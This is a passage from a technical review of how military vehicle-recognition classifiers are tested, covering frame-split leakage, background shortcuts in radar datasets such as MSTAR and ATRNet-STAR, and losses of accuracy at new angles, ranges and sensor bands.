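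Bootstrapping by vehicle works well when the trial has many vehicles. With ten, the resamples can contain only the results from those ten. If all three failed passes belong to one vehicle, about 35% of the resamples leave that vehicle out and score 100%, and the bootstrap interval runs from 70% to 100%. Treating the trial as nine good vehicles out of ten gives an exact lower limit of 55%, so the bootstrap's lower limit is much too optimistic. After a trial with no failures, the bootstrap is useless because no resample contains a failure either. Resampling within vehicle types is also risky in a trial this small, because with two vehicles per type it captures on average only half the true variance between vehicles.

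The other method is a mixed model, usually a logistic regression of the form

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + b(type) + u(vehicle),

where p is the chance of a correct answer, a sets the general level, b shifts it for each type, and u is a deviation specific to each vehicle. The model assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve with variance τ², which it estimates from the data. Testers can add similar terms for days and sites, provided the trial had several of each.

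With only ten vehicles, the estimate of τ² is often zero. If the three failed passes fell on three different vehicles, the variance of the vehicles' failure rates is 0.026, slightly less than the 0.030 expected from 30 independent passes. A model fitted to the passes without type effects will then give an estimate of zero for τ² and roughly the same interval as for 30 independent passes. Some analysts sensibly put a Bayesian prior on τ² to keep the estimate above zero, but with so few vehicles the prior largely determines the width of the interval.

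### Splitting frames at random

Correlation between a trial's images makes the margin of error too small. It can also raise the score itself when developers train on some of the images and test on the rest, a problem machine-learning researchers call leakage. If the developers assign frames at random, nearly every test frame has a close neighbour in the training set, and the recogniser can classify the test frame correctly because it has memorised that neighbour.

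In *A comparison of target detection algorithms*, Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019) tested a neural detector, Faster R-CNN, on DSIAC and described their results as preliminary. According to Poster and colleagues, the training set contained every hundredth frame of the videos, so a test frame was typically within 50 frames of a training frame, or less than 9 degrees of turn. On a "difficult" test set, which had the smallest and faintest targets, the network found 80% of the targets at 0.01 false alarms per square degree. An older method based on correlation filters found 45%, with 40 times as many false alarms.

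Chen and colleagues (2021) drew 1,620 evenly spaced frames of each of four vehicles at each range and used this pool for both training and testing. They scored three networks by mean average precision, which combines missed targets and false alarms across all thresholds and averages the result over the vehicle types. All three exceeded 96%, even at the farthest ranges, where a person can barely make out the target. Poster and colleagues attribute these high scores to the correlation between frames of the same video.

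The explanation is convincing, though the evidence for it is indirect. In Poster and colleagues' stricter test, one detector scored 75.7% at 5 km, where it had trained on other frames of the same videos, but 19.4% at the easier distance of 4.5 km, where it had not. Safdar and colleagues report 99.6% for a detector tested at its training ranges and 37.7% at an unseen range of 3 km. In both cases the range or the view changed along with the split. *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) compares the images directly by reducing each image of a vehicle to two numbers and plotting them. Under the usual practice of taking every tenth frame, the training and test images covered the same area of the plot, and some pairs looked almost identical. The paper's own split separated the vehicle's orientations in the training and test images by 50 degrees in the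 closest case shown.

The standard test split of ATRNet-STAR is also random. Each view has four images, one per polarisation, and 70% of all images are used for training, so about 97% of the test images have at least one other image of the same view in the training set. Liu and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt network scores 96.0% on this test and 16.5% when the data are split by scene. The scene split also has less than a third as much training data and puts the hardest scenes in the test, so most of the fall may have nothing to do with leakage. Shaya removed the difference in training data by training a ConvNeXt on the two simple scenes and testing it on both held-out images from those scenes and images from new ones. It scored 96.8% on the held-out images and 22.8% on the new scenes, but this comparison still doesn't separate the effect of changing the scene from the effect of removing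 near-duplicates.

A cleaner comparison needs one model and one set of images under both kinds of split. The best examples come from outside target recognition, and the size of the effect varies among them. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection*, Kashyap and Wasu (2026) used 2,048 pairs of satellite image patches from 128 scenes. The classifier's chance of ranking a changed patch above an unchanged one averaged 0.913 with random splits and 0.903 when they kept each scene's patches together. The random split scored higher in only 20 of 30 repetitions. Patches from one scene presumably show different pieces of ground, so they resemble each other much less than video frames of one vehicle do.

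The gap is larger for video. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) concerns a network that separates an image into surface colour and lighting. The network scored 17.65 decibels with frames split at random and 16.16 with whole scenes held out, a drop that corresponds to roughly 40% more squared error. Training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part gave 17.28, so splitting by time removed only a quarter of the inflation, because both parts contained the same characters, materials and lights. By analogy, developers who train a classifier on a trial's morning passes and test it on the afternoon passes have not tested it on new vehicles.

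These figures suggest that the inflation depends on how closely the test images resemble the training images, though they don't supply a correction factor for target recognition. Developers can check this resemblance. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of discarded computer hardware, reduces each image to a 64-bit code and groups images whose codes differ from a central image's in at most six places. After a random split, 75% of its test images had another member of their group in the training set. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) groups pictures from wildlife cameras, which take bursts of nearly identical pictures against an unchanging background. It uses camera identifiers, frame numbers and ten-minute time windows to group the pictures by capture event, and keeps each group on one side of the split.

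Splitting data by group helps only if the groups match the change in conditions that the reliability claim covers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends holding out whole subjects, devices or sites according to where the model will be used. The standard MSTAR test uses training images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and test images taken at 15, but for the eight target types with a single vehicle, that vehicle appears in both sets, so the test does not measure how well a classifier recognizes other vehicles of those types.

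Random splits persist partly because they are easy to make. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), an interview study, one engineer described pooling images from several cars and splitting them 70/30 at random. Members of two other groups said they had never come across leakage in their work.

### Choosing a recogniser on the trial that scores it

A grouped split can still give an inflated score if the developers use the test results to revise the recogniser or choose between versions. Suppose they compare ten versions on the same 30 passes, and every version has a true recognition rate of 90%. Even if the passes are independent, some versions will score higher than others by chance. If the versions also err independently of each other, the best of the ten scores will average 97.4%. With 3,000 passes, it would average just under 91%. Real versions tend to fail on the same vehicles,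 which reduces the bias, but it is still much larger in a small trial than in a large one.

Adjusting a threshold has the same effect. If testers search 100 square kilometres and then set the detection threshold just above the strongest false alarm, the trial will necessarily show no false alarms. Over the next 100 square kilometres of similar ground, the same threshold will produce about one false alarm on average. The upper limit of 0.03 per square kilometre for a search without false alarms applies only if the testers fixed the threshold before the search.

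Evidence on the size of this bias comes mainly from photograph benchmarks that thousands of researchers have used repeatedly. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the old ones explained little of the fall. A study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions, published the same year, also found little overfitting to reused test data.

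That is reassuring for benchmarks with 10,000 test images or more, where chance differences between models are small, but much less so for a recogniser tested on ten vehicles. Its developers can set some vehicles aside until they have fixed every setting, as Shaya did with his test images, which he used once. Or they can use nested cross-validation, in which they leave out one vehicle at a time, make all their choices on the other nine and then score the one left out. With two vehicles of each type, every round trains on a single example of the type it tests, so the score may underestimate how well a recogniser trained on all ten would perform.

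## Is the classifier recognising the target or the test site?

According to a well-known story, an army once trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly sorted even the photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but it failed on a new batch. Someone then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without came from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

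There is no good evidence for the story that a neural network trained to detect tanks learned some other difference between the photographs. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, compares about twenty versions and finds that they disagree on almost every detail. Some put the tanks in sunshine and others under cloud, and in one the difference is in how two rolls of film were developed. The date ranges from the 1960s to the 1991 Gulf War. The earliest printed version in the essay comes from a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend". *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about an earlier search, considers a widely reused image collection as the source but rules it out because the story was already in print by 1992.

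The essay traces the story to a question at a meeting in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled in 2013 that he had heard a talk there about a network that detected tanks, and had suggested that it was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. The talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who were building a classifier for aerial photographs. There is no record that anyone confirmed Fredkin's suspicion, and the project's early studies already included a step to remove overall brightness. Kanal and Randall could not publish their results because the Army classified the final reports.

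The essay also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem, since modern networks are usually trained first on large, varied collections of photographs and often work well in new settings. Field-trial data lack that variety because all the images may come from one or two sites. Researchers have measured the problem directly in radar images of vehicles.

### How a collection plan ties vehicles to the ground

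In a typical trial the crew parks a vehicle and the sensor passes it from several directions, so every image of that vehicle shows the same patch of ground. If each type has its own patch, the classifier can identify the type from the ground. The patches can differ even in a field that looks uniform. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that the MSTAR scenes are all flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echo. The schedule can have the same effect. If the crew records the tanks on a dry day and the trucks after rain, the classifier can learn to treat wet soil as a sign of a truck.

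Machine-learning researchers use the term "shortcut" for a cue that separates the classes in the collected data but is not part of the target. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors on that data, and relying on a shortcut reduces them just as well as relying on a cue on the target.

More passes at the same site can't reveal a shortcut of this kind. Suppose that in the invented trial the ten vehicles never leave their parking places. One classifier, V, uses only the vehicle, and another, G, uses only the ground, and each has a 90% chance of being right on any pass. A tester who wants to know which of the two is in the box can update the odds with Bayes' rule:

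P(V | results) / P(G | results) = [P(V) / P(G)] × [P(results | V) / P(results | G)].

The last fraction is 1, because both classifiers are equally likely to produce any given set of results. The odds are therefore the same after 3,000 passes as before the first. Holding back some of the images for testing doesn't help, since they show the same ground. But if a tank and a truck swap places, V will usually still classify them correctly, while G will tend to mistake each for the other.

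### The background in MSTAR

Shaya traces the evidence that MSTAR has this problem to papers published by Schumacher and colleagues in 2004 and 2005. They showed that several recognition methods scored highly by using clutter (the echo from the ground around the vehicle), which the training and test images shared. They warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2021), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues took a trained neural network that scored 98% and blacked out the target, its shadow or the clutter in the test images. According to Shaya's summary, accuracy fell to 27% without the target and to 33% without the clutter. The shadow, the dark area behind the vehicle that the radar beam can't reach, mattered least.

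Li and colleagues measured how much each region adds to a network's score for the correct type. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be the score when the network sees only the regions in S and noise fills the rest. With C for clutter, T for target and H for shadow, the contribution of the clutter is

φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(C,H) − v(H)] + ⅓[v(C,T,H) − v(T,H)].

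The clutter's contribution is the average gain from adding it, over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%. The network with the highest share, a ConvNeXt, also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, so test accuracy did not reveal its reliance on clutter.

They also found that the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness in MSTAR differs between target types and follows much the same pattern in the training and test images, so it can serve as a cue to the type. When they rescaled the clutter to remove this cue, the clutter contributed less to the classification, but large networks still used the texture of the ground. Nobody outside the programme can say exactly why the ground differs by type, because the relevant details of the collection are not public.

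By contrast, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) applies three methods for mapping which pixels influence a network's answer, and concludes that its MSTAR network used only target information. But Heiligers and Huizing, in a 2018 paper that Shaya summarises, used one of the same methods, Grad-CAM, and found that their network relied on clutter for six of the ten target types. Reliance on clutter evidently varies between networks, so finding that one network uses only the target doesn't show that another does.

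### Naming the vehicle without seeing it

In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shaya measured how well a network performs when the vehicle is hidden. He trained a ConvNeXt separately on full images, on images with a black square over the vehicle, and on images with everything outside that square blacked out (target only). He tested each network with the same masking used in its training. The figures are averages over three training runs that differed only in random seed.

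| Test | Full image | Background only | Target only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, random split | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from the training scenes | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, the black square was 96 pixels wide in a 128-pixel-wide image, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A 64-pixel square gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%, so the useful information isn't confined to the strip beside the vehicle. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the 16-pixel frame and 80.6% on full images, so the effect doesn't depend on a large pretrained network.

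Liu and colleagues criticise MSTAR for a false correlation between target and background, and in ATRNet-STAR they varied both the scene and the vehicle's position in the image. On ATRNet-STAR's random split, a network can still identify the vehicle type in 63.3% of images with the vehicle hidden, 25 times the chance rate. Leakage probably explains part of this accuracy. Even though Shaya limited the training data, about 65% of the test images would have had another polarisation of the same view in the training set, so the network could recognise that exact patch of ground. The MSTAR result is less affected by this leakage because its training and test images come from different depression angles.

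The mask itself can also reveal the vehicle's class. Shaya made every square the same size so that it would not indicate the size of the vehicle, and a network he trained on the mask's outline alone scored 5.2% on the random split. He also set the contrast from the visible pixels only, because a bright vehicle could otherwise darken the ground around it in the processed image and leave a trace after the vehicle was removed. Shadows may still reveal the class, since a vehicle 3 m high casts a shadow about 11 m long at a depression angle of 15 degrees, and part of it may lie outside the square.

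### What happens in new scenes

In the official scene test for ATRNet-STAR, networks train on sandstone and bare-soil images and are tested on city, factory and woodland images. When Shaya hid the background in both training and testing, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%. It improved in all three, from about 4 percentage points in woodland to nearly 9 in the factory. The background had been misleading the networks in the new scenes.

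The background-only network dropped from 75.6% to 6.9% in the new scenes, close to the 5.2% that the mask outline alone achieved. This is also some evidence against the shadow explanation, because a shadow's length depends on the vehicle's height and should have remained useful in those scenes, although buildings and trees make shadows harder to see.

The shortcut explains only part of the failure, however. Full-image accuracy was 74 points lower in the new scenes than in the training scenes, and hiding the background recovered 8 of those points. The target-only network's accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8%. One reason may be that its input still included much of the surrounding ground. The square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45, less than a third of the square's area. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues explain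 that buildings and roadside trees can block the radar's view of a vehicle, and that echoes from nearby trees can overlap it. Near-duplicates probably also inflate the 94.7%.

Differences in viewing angle seem to matter less here. The city images have finer azimuth steps than the training images, so many city views fall between the training views. The factory images have the same steps as the training images, yet full-image accuracy was less than 2 points higher on them than on the city images.

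Liu and colleagues had already found low scores in the same test. Eight networks that use only the strength of the echo scored between 12.9% and 33.6%, and two that also use its phase scored 26.1% and 29.7%. The best, HDANet, also learns to separate the target from the background during training, which fits the view that background is part of the problem. HDANet scored 89.1% on the random split, against ConvNeXt's 96.0%, but twice as high as ConvNeXt in new scenes. A buyer choosing between the two by their random-split scores would have picked the worse one for a new site.

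Six detectors had a mean average precision between 83.5% and 95.5% on the random split, and between 20.4% and 37.2% in new scenes. The detector that ranked first on the random split ranked last in the new scenes.

These rankings are not very stable, because they depend heavily on training details. In woodland, ConvNeXt scored 4.2% in the official tests and 20.0% in Shaya's. His three runs show how much chance in training affects the result, but they all use the same vehicles and the same three new scenes, so they provide little evidence of how much the result would vary at other sites.

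### A network trained on radar images

Shaya's ConvNeXt had learned from ordinary photographs before he trained it on radar data. To test whether a network trained on more radar data would rely more on the vehicle, he repeated the experiments with SARATR-X. This is a foundation model, a network trained on a broad collection of data before being adapted to particular tasks. SARATR-X had learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of them.

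SARATR-X outscored ConvNeXt when the vehicle was hidden, by 79.2% to 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% to 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. The two scored almost the same on full images. In new scenes, SARATR-X scored 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the target square alone, so the background lowered its score too. Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of radar images may train a network to model terrain texture, but he did not test this.

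He concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but the experiment shows only that SARATR-X can extract more information from the background when nothing else is available. The gain from hiding the background in new scenes is a more direct sign of reliance, and it was similar for both networks, at 9.3 points for SARATR-X and 8.0 for ConvNeXt.

The comparison also covers only one foundation model and one way of adapting it. Shaya had to enlarge the images from 128 to 224 pixels to fit SARATR-X, and he did not search for the best training settings for either network. SARATR-X beat ConvNeXt by 19.5% to 16.5% in the official scene test, but it would not be reliable at a new site whichever network ranked higher.

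### What masking can and cannot diagnose

A high background-only score means that something outside the masked area reveals the vehicle type, so the ordinary test score can't prove that the classifier recognises vehicles. But Shaya's background-only network is a separate network that could learn only from the ground. Its score shows how much information was available there, and a network trained on full images may use more or less of it.

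Masking the test images given to an already trained network, as Belloni and colleagues did, comes closer to measuring what that network uses. The main objection is that the network was not trained on images with large black areas of this kind, which look like shadows in a radar image. Some of the fall from 98% to 33% may therefore be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the clutter. Li and colleagues filled the hidden regions with noise partly for this reason, though noise is unfamiliar too. Using the same mask in training and testing largely avoids the problem, but it means studying a different network.

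Another option is to paste the image of the vehicle onto different ground. Shaya cites work on MSTAR by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images. Swapping leaves no black areas, but the edge of the pasted vehicle may look unnatural, and the new image lacks any echoes that bounced between the vehicle and the ground. Physically moving the vehicles during a trial avoids both problems.

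A low background-only score is only partly reassuring, because another network might find a cue that the first one missed. A high target-only score doesn't prove that the network has learned the vehicle type, either. MSTAR has only one vehicle for most types, so the 98.5% may partly reflect recognition of individual vehicles. A network can also use a missing side skirt, or an engine that happens to be warm in every infrared image of one type, as a shortcut, and masking out the background would not remove these cues. On ATRNet-STAR, the target-only network scored 94.7% when tested in the training scenes but failed in the new ones.

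### When context is a legitimate cue

Some cues outside the vehicle's outline are a sound basis for recognition because the vehicle produces them, so they can appear at any site where the ground and the view allow it. A radar shadow gives information about the vehicle's height and shape, and Heiligers and Huizing's network scored 77.0% on MSTAR from shadows alone. Tracks in soft ground can show whether a vehicle has wheels.

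The place where a vehicle stands is a less dependable cue, because people decide where vehicles go. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* includes one reader's memory of a lecturer from Czechoslovakia who expected to see tanks on a motorway, as most British people did not. Each expectation was reasonable in its own country. If a vehicle's appearance depends only on its type, and not on where it stands, the correct way to combine the two sources of information is

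P(type | appearance, place) ∝ P(appearance | type) × P(type | place).

In a trial, the crew's parking plan determines which types of vehicle appear in which places. If every tank stood on the same patch of grass, a classifier can learn to identify tanks by that patch. Relying on location is justified only if vehicle types and locations are related in the same way where the classifier will be used, and a trial with parked vehicles gives no evidence of that.

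Even accurate knowledge of a place can make a classifier misidentify vehicles that are rare there. Suppose the appearance of a vehicle on a road favours a tank over a truck by 4 to 1, but trucks are nine times as common as tanks on that road. The combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour of a truck. A classifier that calls it a truck will be right more often than not, but it will misidentify every tank on the road that looks like this. Someone who worries most about unusual cases, such as an ambulance parked among armoured personnel carriers, may prefer a classifier that ignores the surroundings, even if its average accuracy is lower.

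## How far do results carry to new angles, ranges and sensors?

A classifier that ignores the background can still fail when a vehicle is observed from a new direction, from farther away or with a different sensor. In the published experiments, new viewing angles and long ranges reduced accuracy far more than a new radar frequency did. Part of that difference comes from how researchers designed the tests.

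### Why a radar image changes with the angle

A vehicle's shadow and layover in a radar image depend strongly on the depression angle, d. On flat ground, a vehicle of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan d. Layover occurs because a radar locates each reflecting point by its distance. The roof is closer to the radar than the ground directly below it, so the processing places the roof's echo too near the radar. In an image with distances measured along the ground, the shift is h × tan d. The table gives both lengths for a vehicle 3 m high.

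| Depression angle | Shadow length | Layover shift |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 11.2 m | 0.8 m |
| 17° | 9.8 m | 0.9 m |
| 30° | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |
| 45° | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 60° | 1.7 m | 5.2 m |

The strongest echoes also come from different parts of the vehicle as the viewing angle changes. A flat plate acts like a mirror, so it sends back a strong echo only when it squarely faces the radar. A vertical side and the ground form a corner that returns the beam at any depression angle, but only while the side faces the radar in azimuth. Turning the vehicle a few degrees can therefore remove its brightest feature. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists layover, shadows and multiple reflections among the reasons it is hard for image generators to produce radar views at a chosen angle.

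Keydel and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that a recogniser comparing images with measured examples is limited to the situations in its reference data, whereas one that predicts images from a model can adjust its predictions to a new angle. A neural network trained on measured images has the same limitation as the first kind, except where it learns features that hold across angles.

### New depression angles and azimuths

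Liu and colleagues changed one condition at a time in ATRNet-STAR and tested ten networks on each change.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | Lowest and highest of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 76.4% to 96.4% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 39.2% to 63.2% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 45° | 45.1% | 19.2% to 45.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 8.1% to 21.3% |
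| Azimuth, from 0°–60° to all others | 21.1% | 14.9% to 29.0% |
| Radar band, from X to Ku | 88.4% | 60.9% to 89.2% |
| Radar band, from Ku to X | 84.6% | 60.9% to 89.1% |
| Polarisation, from one to the other three | 83.1% | 49.0% to 84.6% |

At 60°, ConvNeXt classified about one in five images correctly, although it had trained on the same 40 types in the same five scenes at 15°. Comparing this with the 96.0% from the random split somewhat overstates the effect of the angle, because the random split put near-duplicates of the training images into the test and gave the network about three times as many training images.

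The azimuth test was even harder. The networks were trained on views from a 60-degree sector and tested on views from all other directions. Outside the city, the radar sampled azimuth only every 30 degrees, so the training data covered only two or three directions per vehicle. The best network, ViT, scored 29.0%, although it had been the worst of the ten on the random split.

Accuracy depended on more than distance from the training sector. All ten networks did best between 300° and 360°, where ViT scored 44.4%. Most vehicles are nearly symmetrical, so a view from 330° is roughly the mirror image of a view from 30°. Nine networks also did better between 180° and 240°, the sector farthest from the training views, than in either neighbouring sector. This is probably because a vehicle facing the opposite way has its long axis along the same line.

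### The angle gap with a fixed amount of data

To separate the effect of the angle from the effect of having less data, Shaya always trained ConvNeXt on 230 images of each of the 40 types, divided equally among one, two or three of the four depression angles. He then tested the network at every angle left out of training. There are 14 such training sets and 28 combinations of training set and test angle. Mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away.

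Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-back images from that same angle. Since Shaya drew those images from the same views as the training images, leakage probably inflates these scores and makes the drop over the first 15° look larger than it is. The further drops to 39% and 26% don't have this problem.

Adding training angles did not improve accuracy at a given gap between training and test angles. At a gap of 15°, mean accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. For a test at 45°, accuracy was 71.0% after training at 30° alone and 71.3% after training on both sides, at 30° and 60°. It was 63.9% after training at 15° and 30°, because half the images came from the more distant angle, 15°.

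Collecting images at more than one angle can still help. A network trained only on images at 15° scored 41.0% at 45°, and replacing half of those images with ones at 30° raised the score to 63.9%. Another angle is valuable when it is closer to the angle at which the classifier will be used, so testers who don't know that angle in advance have good reason to fly at several. In a real trial, a flight at a new angle usually adds images instead of replacing others, and Shaya did not test larger collections.

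Adding training images from the same angle seems to help mainly at nearby angles. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt was trained on more than twice as many 15° images per target type as Shaya's network. It scored 63.2% at 30°, compared with 54.6% for Shaya's, but at 60° the two scored about the same (21.3% and 22.4%). The networks were also trained differently, so the comparison is rough.

The gap between training and test angles accounts for only about half of the variance in accuracy across Shaya's 28 results, although he concludes that it largely determines accuracy. Much of the rest depends on the test angle. When the training angle was 15° from the test angle, accuracy averaged 65% in tests at 30° and 39% in tests at 60°. Swapping the training and test angles also changed accuracy, from 49.8% when training at 60° and testing at 45° to 41.6% for the reverse. A buyer therefore can't predict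 the loss of accuracy at a new angle from the size of the gap alone.

He suggests that shadow length, layover and the dominant reflectors all change fastest at steep angles, but he did not test this explanation. Geometrically, layover does change fastest at steep angles, but shadows shorten fastest at shallow ones. Neither effect changes fastest between 30° and 45°, which was the easiest step in both directions, with accuracies of 71% to 72%.

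The standard MSTAR test trains on images taken at a 17° depression angle and tests on images taken at 15°. For a vehicle 3 m high, this change lengthens the shadow by 1.4 m and changes the layover by about 11 cm, well below the radar's resolution of 30 cm. ConvNeXt's 99.1% on that test is therefore no evidence of how it would perform at 30°. Shaya's angles are 15° apart, so his results can't show how accuracy falls as the gap grows from 2° to 15°.

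A few passes at a new angle may not reveal even a large loss of accuracy. A recogniser that is right 63% of the time, like ConvNeXt at 30°, would get all three of three passes right one time in four, so the three steep passes in the invented trial could easily have come from a recogniser that poor.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs also lose accuracy at unfamiliar angles, so the problem is not limited to radar. In 2019, Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, and tested such networks on the resulting images. The networks recognised the objects easily in their usual poses but misclassified them in 97% of all possible poses. The same year, Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in deliberately varied positions, viewpoints and rooms. Networks performed 40% to 45% worse on it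 than on earlier collections, though the change of rooms contributed to the drop. Neither study used vehicles seen from the air, so neither measured how large the loss would be for a drone's camera.

### Fewer pixels and less contrast at long range

With a fixed lens, a vehicle twice as far away covers a quarter as many pixels. In the DSIAC infrared videos, the average box around a vehicle measures 61 by 24 pixels at 1 km, 30 by 12 at 2 km and 14 by 5 or 6 at 4 km.

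The air between camera and target also weakens the contrast. If each kilometre of air removes a fifth of the remaining apparent temperature difference between a vehicle and its background, about a third is left at 5 km. If humid air removes two fifths per kilometre, only 8% is left. A result at 5 km on a clear night is therefore weak evidence of performance at 5 km in haze, even though the vehicle covers the same number of pixels.

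The best-known rule relating detail to recognition dates from 1958. John Johnson, a US Army researcher, had observers view targets through night-vision equipment and measured how fine a pattern of light and dark bars they could resolve at the same distance. He expressed his results as the number of bar pairs that would fit across the target's smaller dimension. For a 50% chance of success, observers needed about one pair to detect a target, four to recognise its class and 6.4 to identify its type.

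A digital camera needs at least two pixels per line pair, so Johnson's figures correspond to about 8 pixels for recognition and 13 for identification. The average DSIAC vehicle is 13 pixels high between 1.5 and 2 km, and 8 pixels high just short of 3 km. The Johnson criteria describe human observers and do not limit what a network can do, and later Army models replaced the fixed counts with measures that also account for contrast. The criteria are still useful for checking whether a result is plausible. If a network classifies vehicles by type with high accuracy at 5 km, where they are 4 pixels high, it may be using something other than the vehicles.

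### Unseen ranges in infrared video

Poster and colleagues trained detectors on DSIAC videos at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 km and tested them at the distances halfway between. They used every tenth frame, covering eight vehicle types by day and by night. Because the vehicles drove in circles at every distance, the test included no new azimuths. The table gives mean average precision for YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector, and for a network the researchers designed. Scores at the training ranges come from held-out frames of the same videos.

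| Range | Average box, in pixels | Range in training? | YOLOv5s | Poster and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 60.8 × 23.7 | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 1.5 km | 39.6 × 15.7 | no | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 2 km | 30.3 × 11.7 | yes | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2.5 km | 22.9 × 9.5 | no | 44.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 km | 19.2 × 7.6 | yes | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 3.5 km | 17.0 × 6.4 | no | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| 4 km | 14.2 × 5.5 | yes | 93.3% | 95.2% |
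| 4.5 km | 12.6 × 4.9 | no | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| 5 km | 12.2 × 4.4 | yes | 75.7% | 87.4% |

Both detectors did worse at 2.5 km than at 3.5 km. The background can explain this, but loss of detail can't, because the vehicles appear larger at 2.5 km. The camera had the same view of the valley at every range from 3 to 4.5 km, so the scene at 3.5 km was already in the detectors' training images. The view at 2.5 km appeared at no other range.

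Poster and colleagues tested this explanation by copying a vehicle that the detector had found and pasting it elsewhere in the same image. YOLOv5s missed most of the copies unless they were pasted with a 100-pixel-wide patch of the original background. A network whose output could depend on an area only 49 pixels wide found nearly all of them. The corresponding area for YOLOv5 is up to 725 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole image.

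Their final design combines two such restricted areas, 41 and 105 pixels wide. It clearly did better at 2.5 km, but the measured margin is probably somewhat too large, because the researchers chose the design by comparing versions on the same test ranges they used for the final scores. They had set aside a fifth of the selected frames for other purposes and did not use them here.

Both detectors failed at 4.5 km, even though the view of the valley was familiar and the range lay between two training ranges. The scoring rule may account for some of this. A detection counts only if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least 50% of their combined area. For a box 4.9 pixels high, an error of two pixels up or down reduces this overlap to 42%, so a detector can find and name the vehicle correctly and still get no credit. But the same rule applied at 5 km, where the scores were much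 higher. This suggests that the detectors had learned where the vehicles appeared in the training videos.

Safdar and colleagues later reported a score of 37.7% at an unseen range of 3 km. This is also a large loss, but the view changed along with the distance, so both could have contributed to it. To separate the two effects, testers would have to record the vehicles at several distances against the same background, or at one distance against several backgrounds.

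Larger detectors did not perform better at new ranges. YOLOv5x, the largest of its family, was the worst overall at the unseen DSIAC ranges and scored 6.8% at 4.5 km. However, it came second of nine detectors on AI-TOD, a varied collection of 28,036 aerial images with very small objects. A large network can evidently benefit from varied training data, but it can also memorise more of a small, uniform collection.

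### Another radar band, another polarisation

Scores fell much less when Liu and colleagues changed the radar's band or polarisation. SARATR-X, the network pretrained on other radar images, scored 96.4% on the random split. It scored about 89% when trained on the X band (wavelength about 3 cm) and tested on the Ku band (about 2 cm), or the reverse. When trained on one polarisation and tested on the other three, it scored 84.6%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the imaging angle affects the target's appearance more than band or polarisation does.

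The comparison is not entirely fair, because the sensor tests changed much less about the image. Each view comes in all four polarisations, so the training images already showed the same vehicle from the same angle on the same ground, and only the echo pattern was new. The band test also kept the same vehicles, scenes and angles, and both bands had the same bandwidth, so the images were equally sharp. These tests isolate the effect of the setting, but they do not show how well a network would perform with a different manufacturer's radar flown on another day. Liu and colleagues left out tests of different resolutions because of the cost.

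The two networks that also use the echo's phase did relatively well in new scenes, but their performance fell more than most when the band, polarisation or depression angle changed. Liu and colleagues explain that phase is more sensitive to such changes than echo strength is. A network chosen for its robustness to one change may therefore be more vulnerable to another.

### The Project Maven figures

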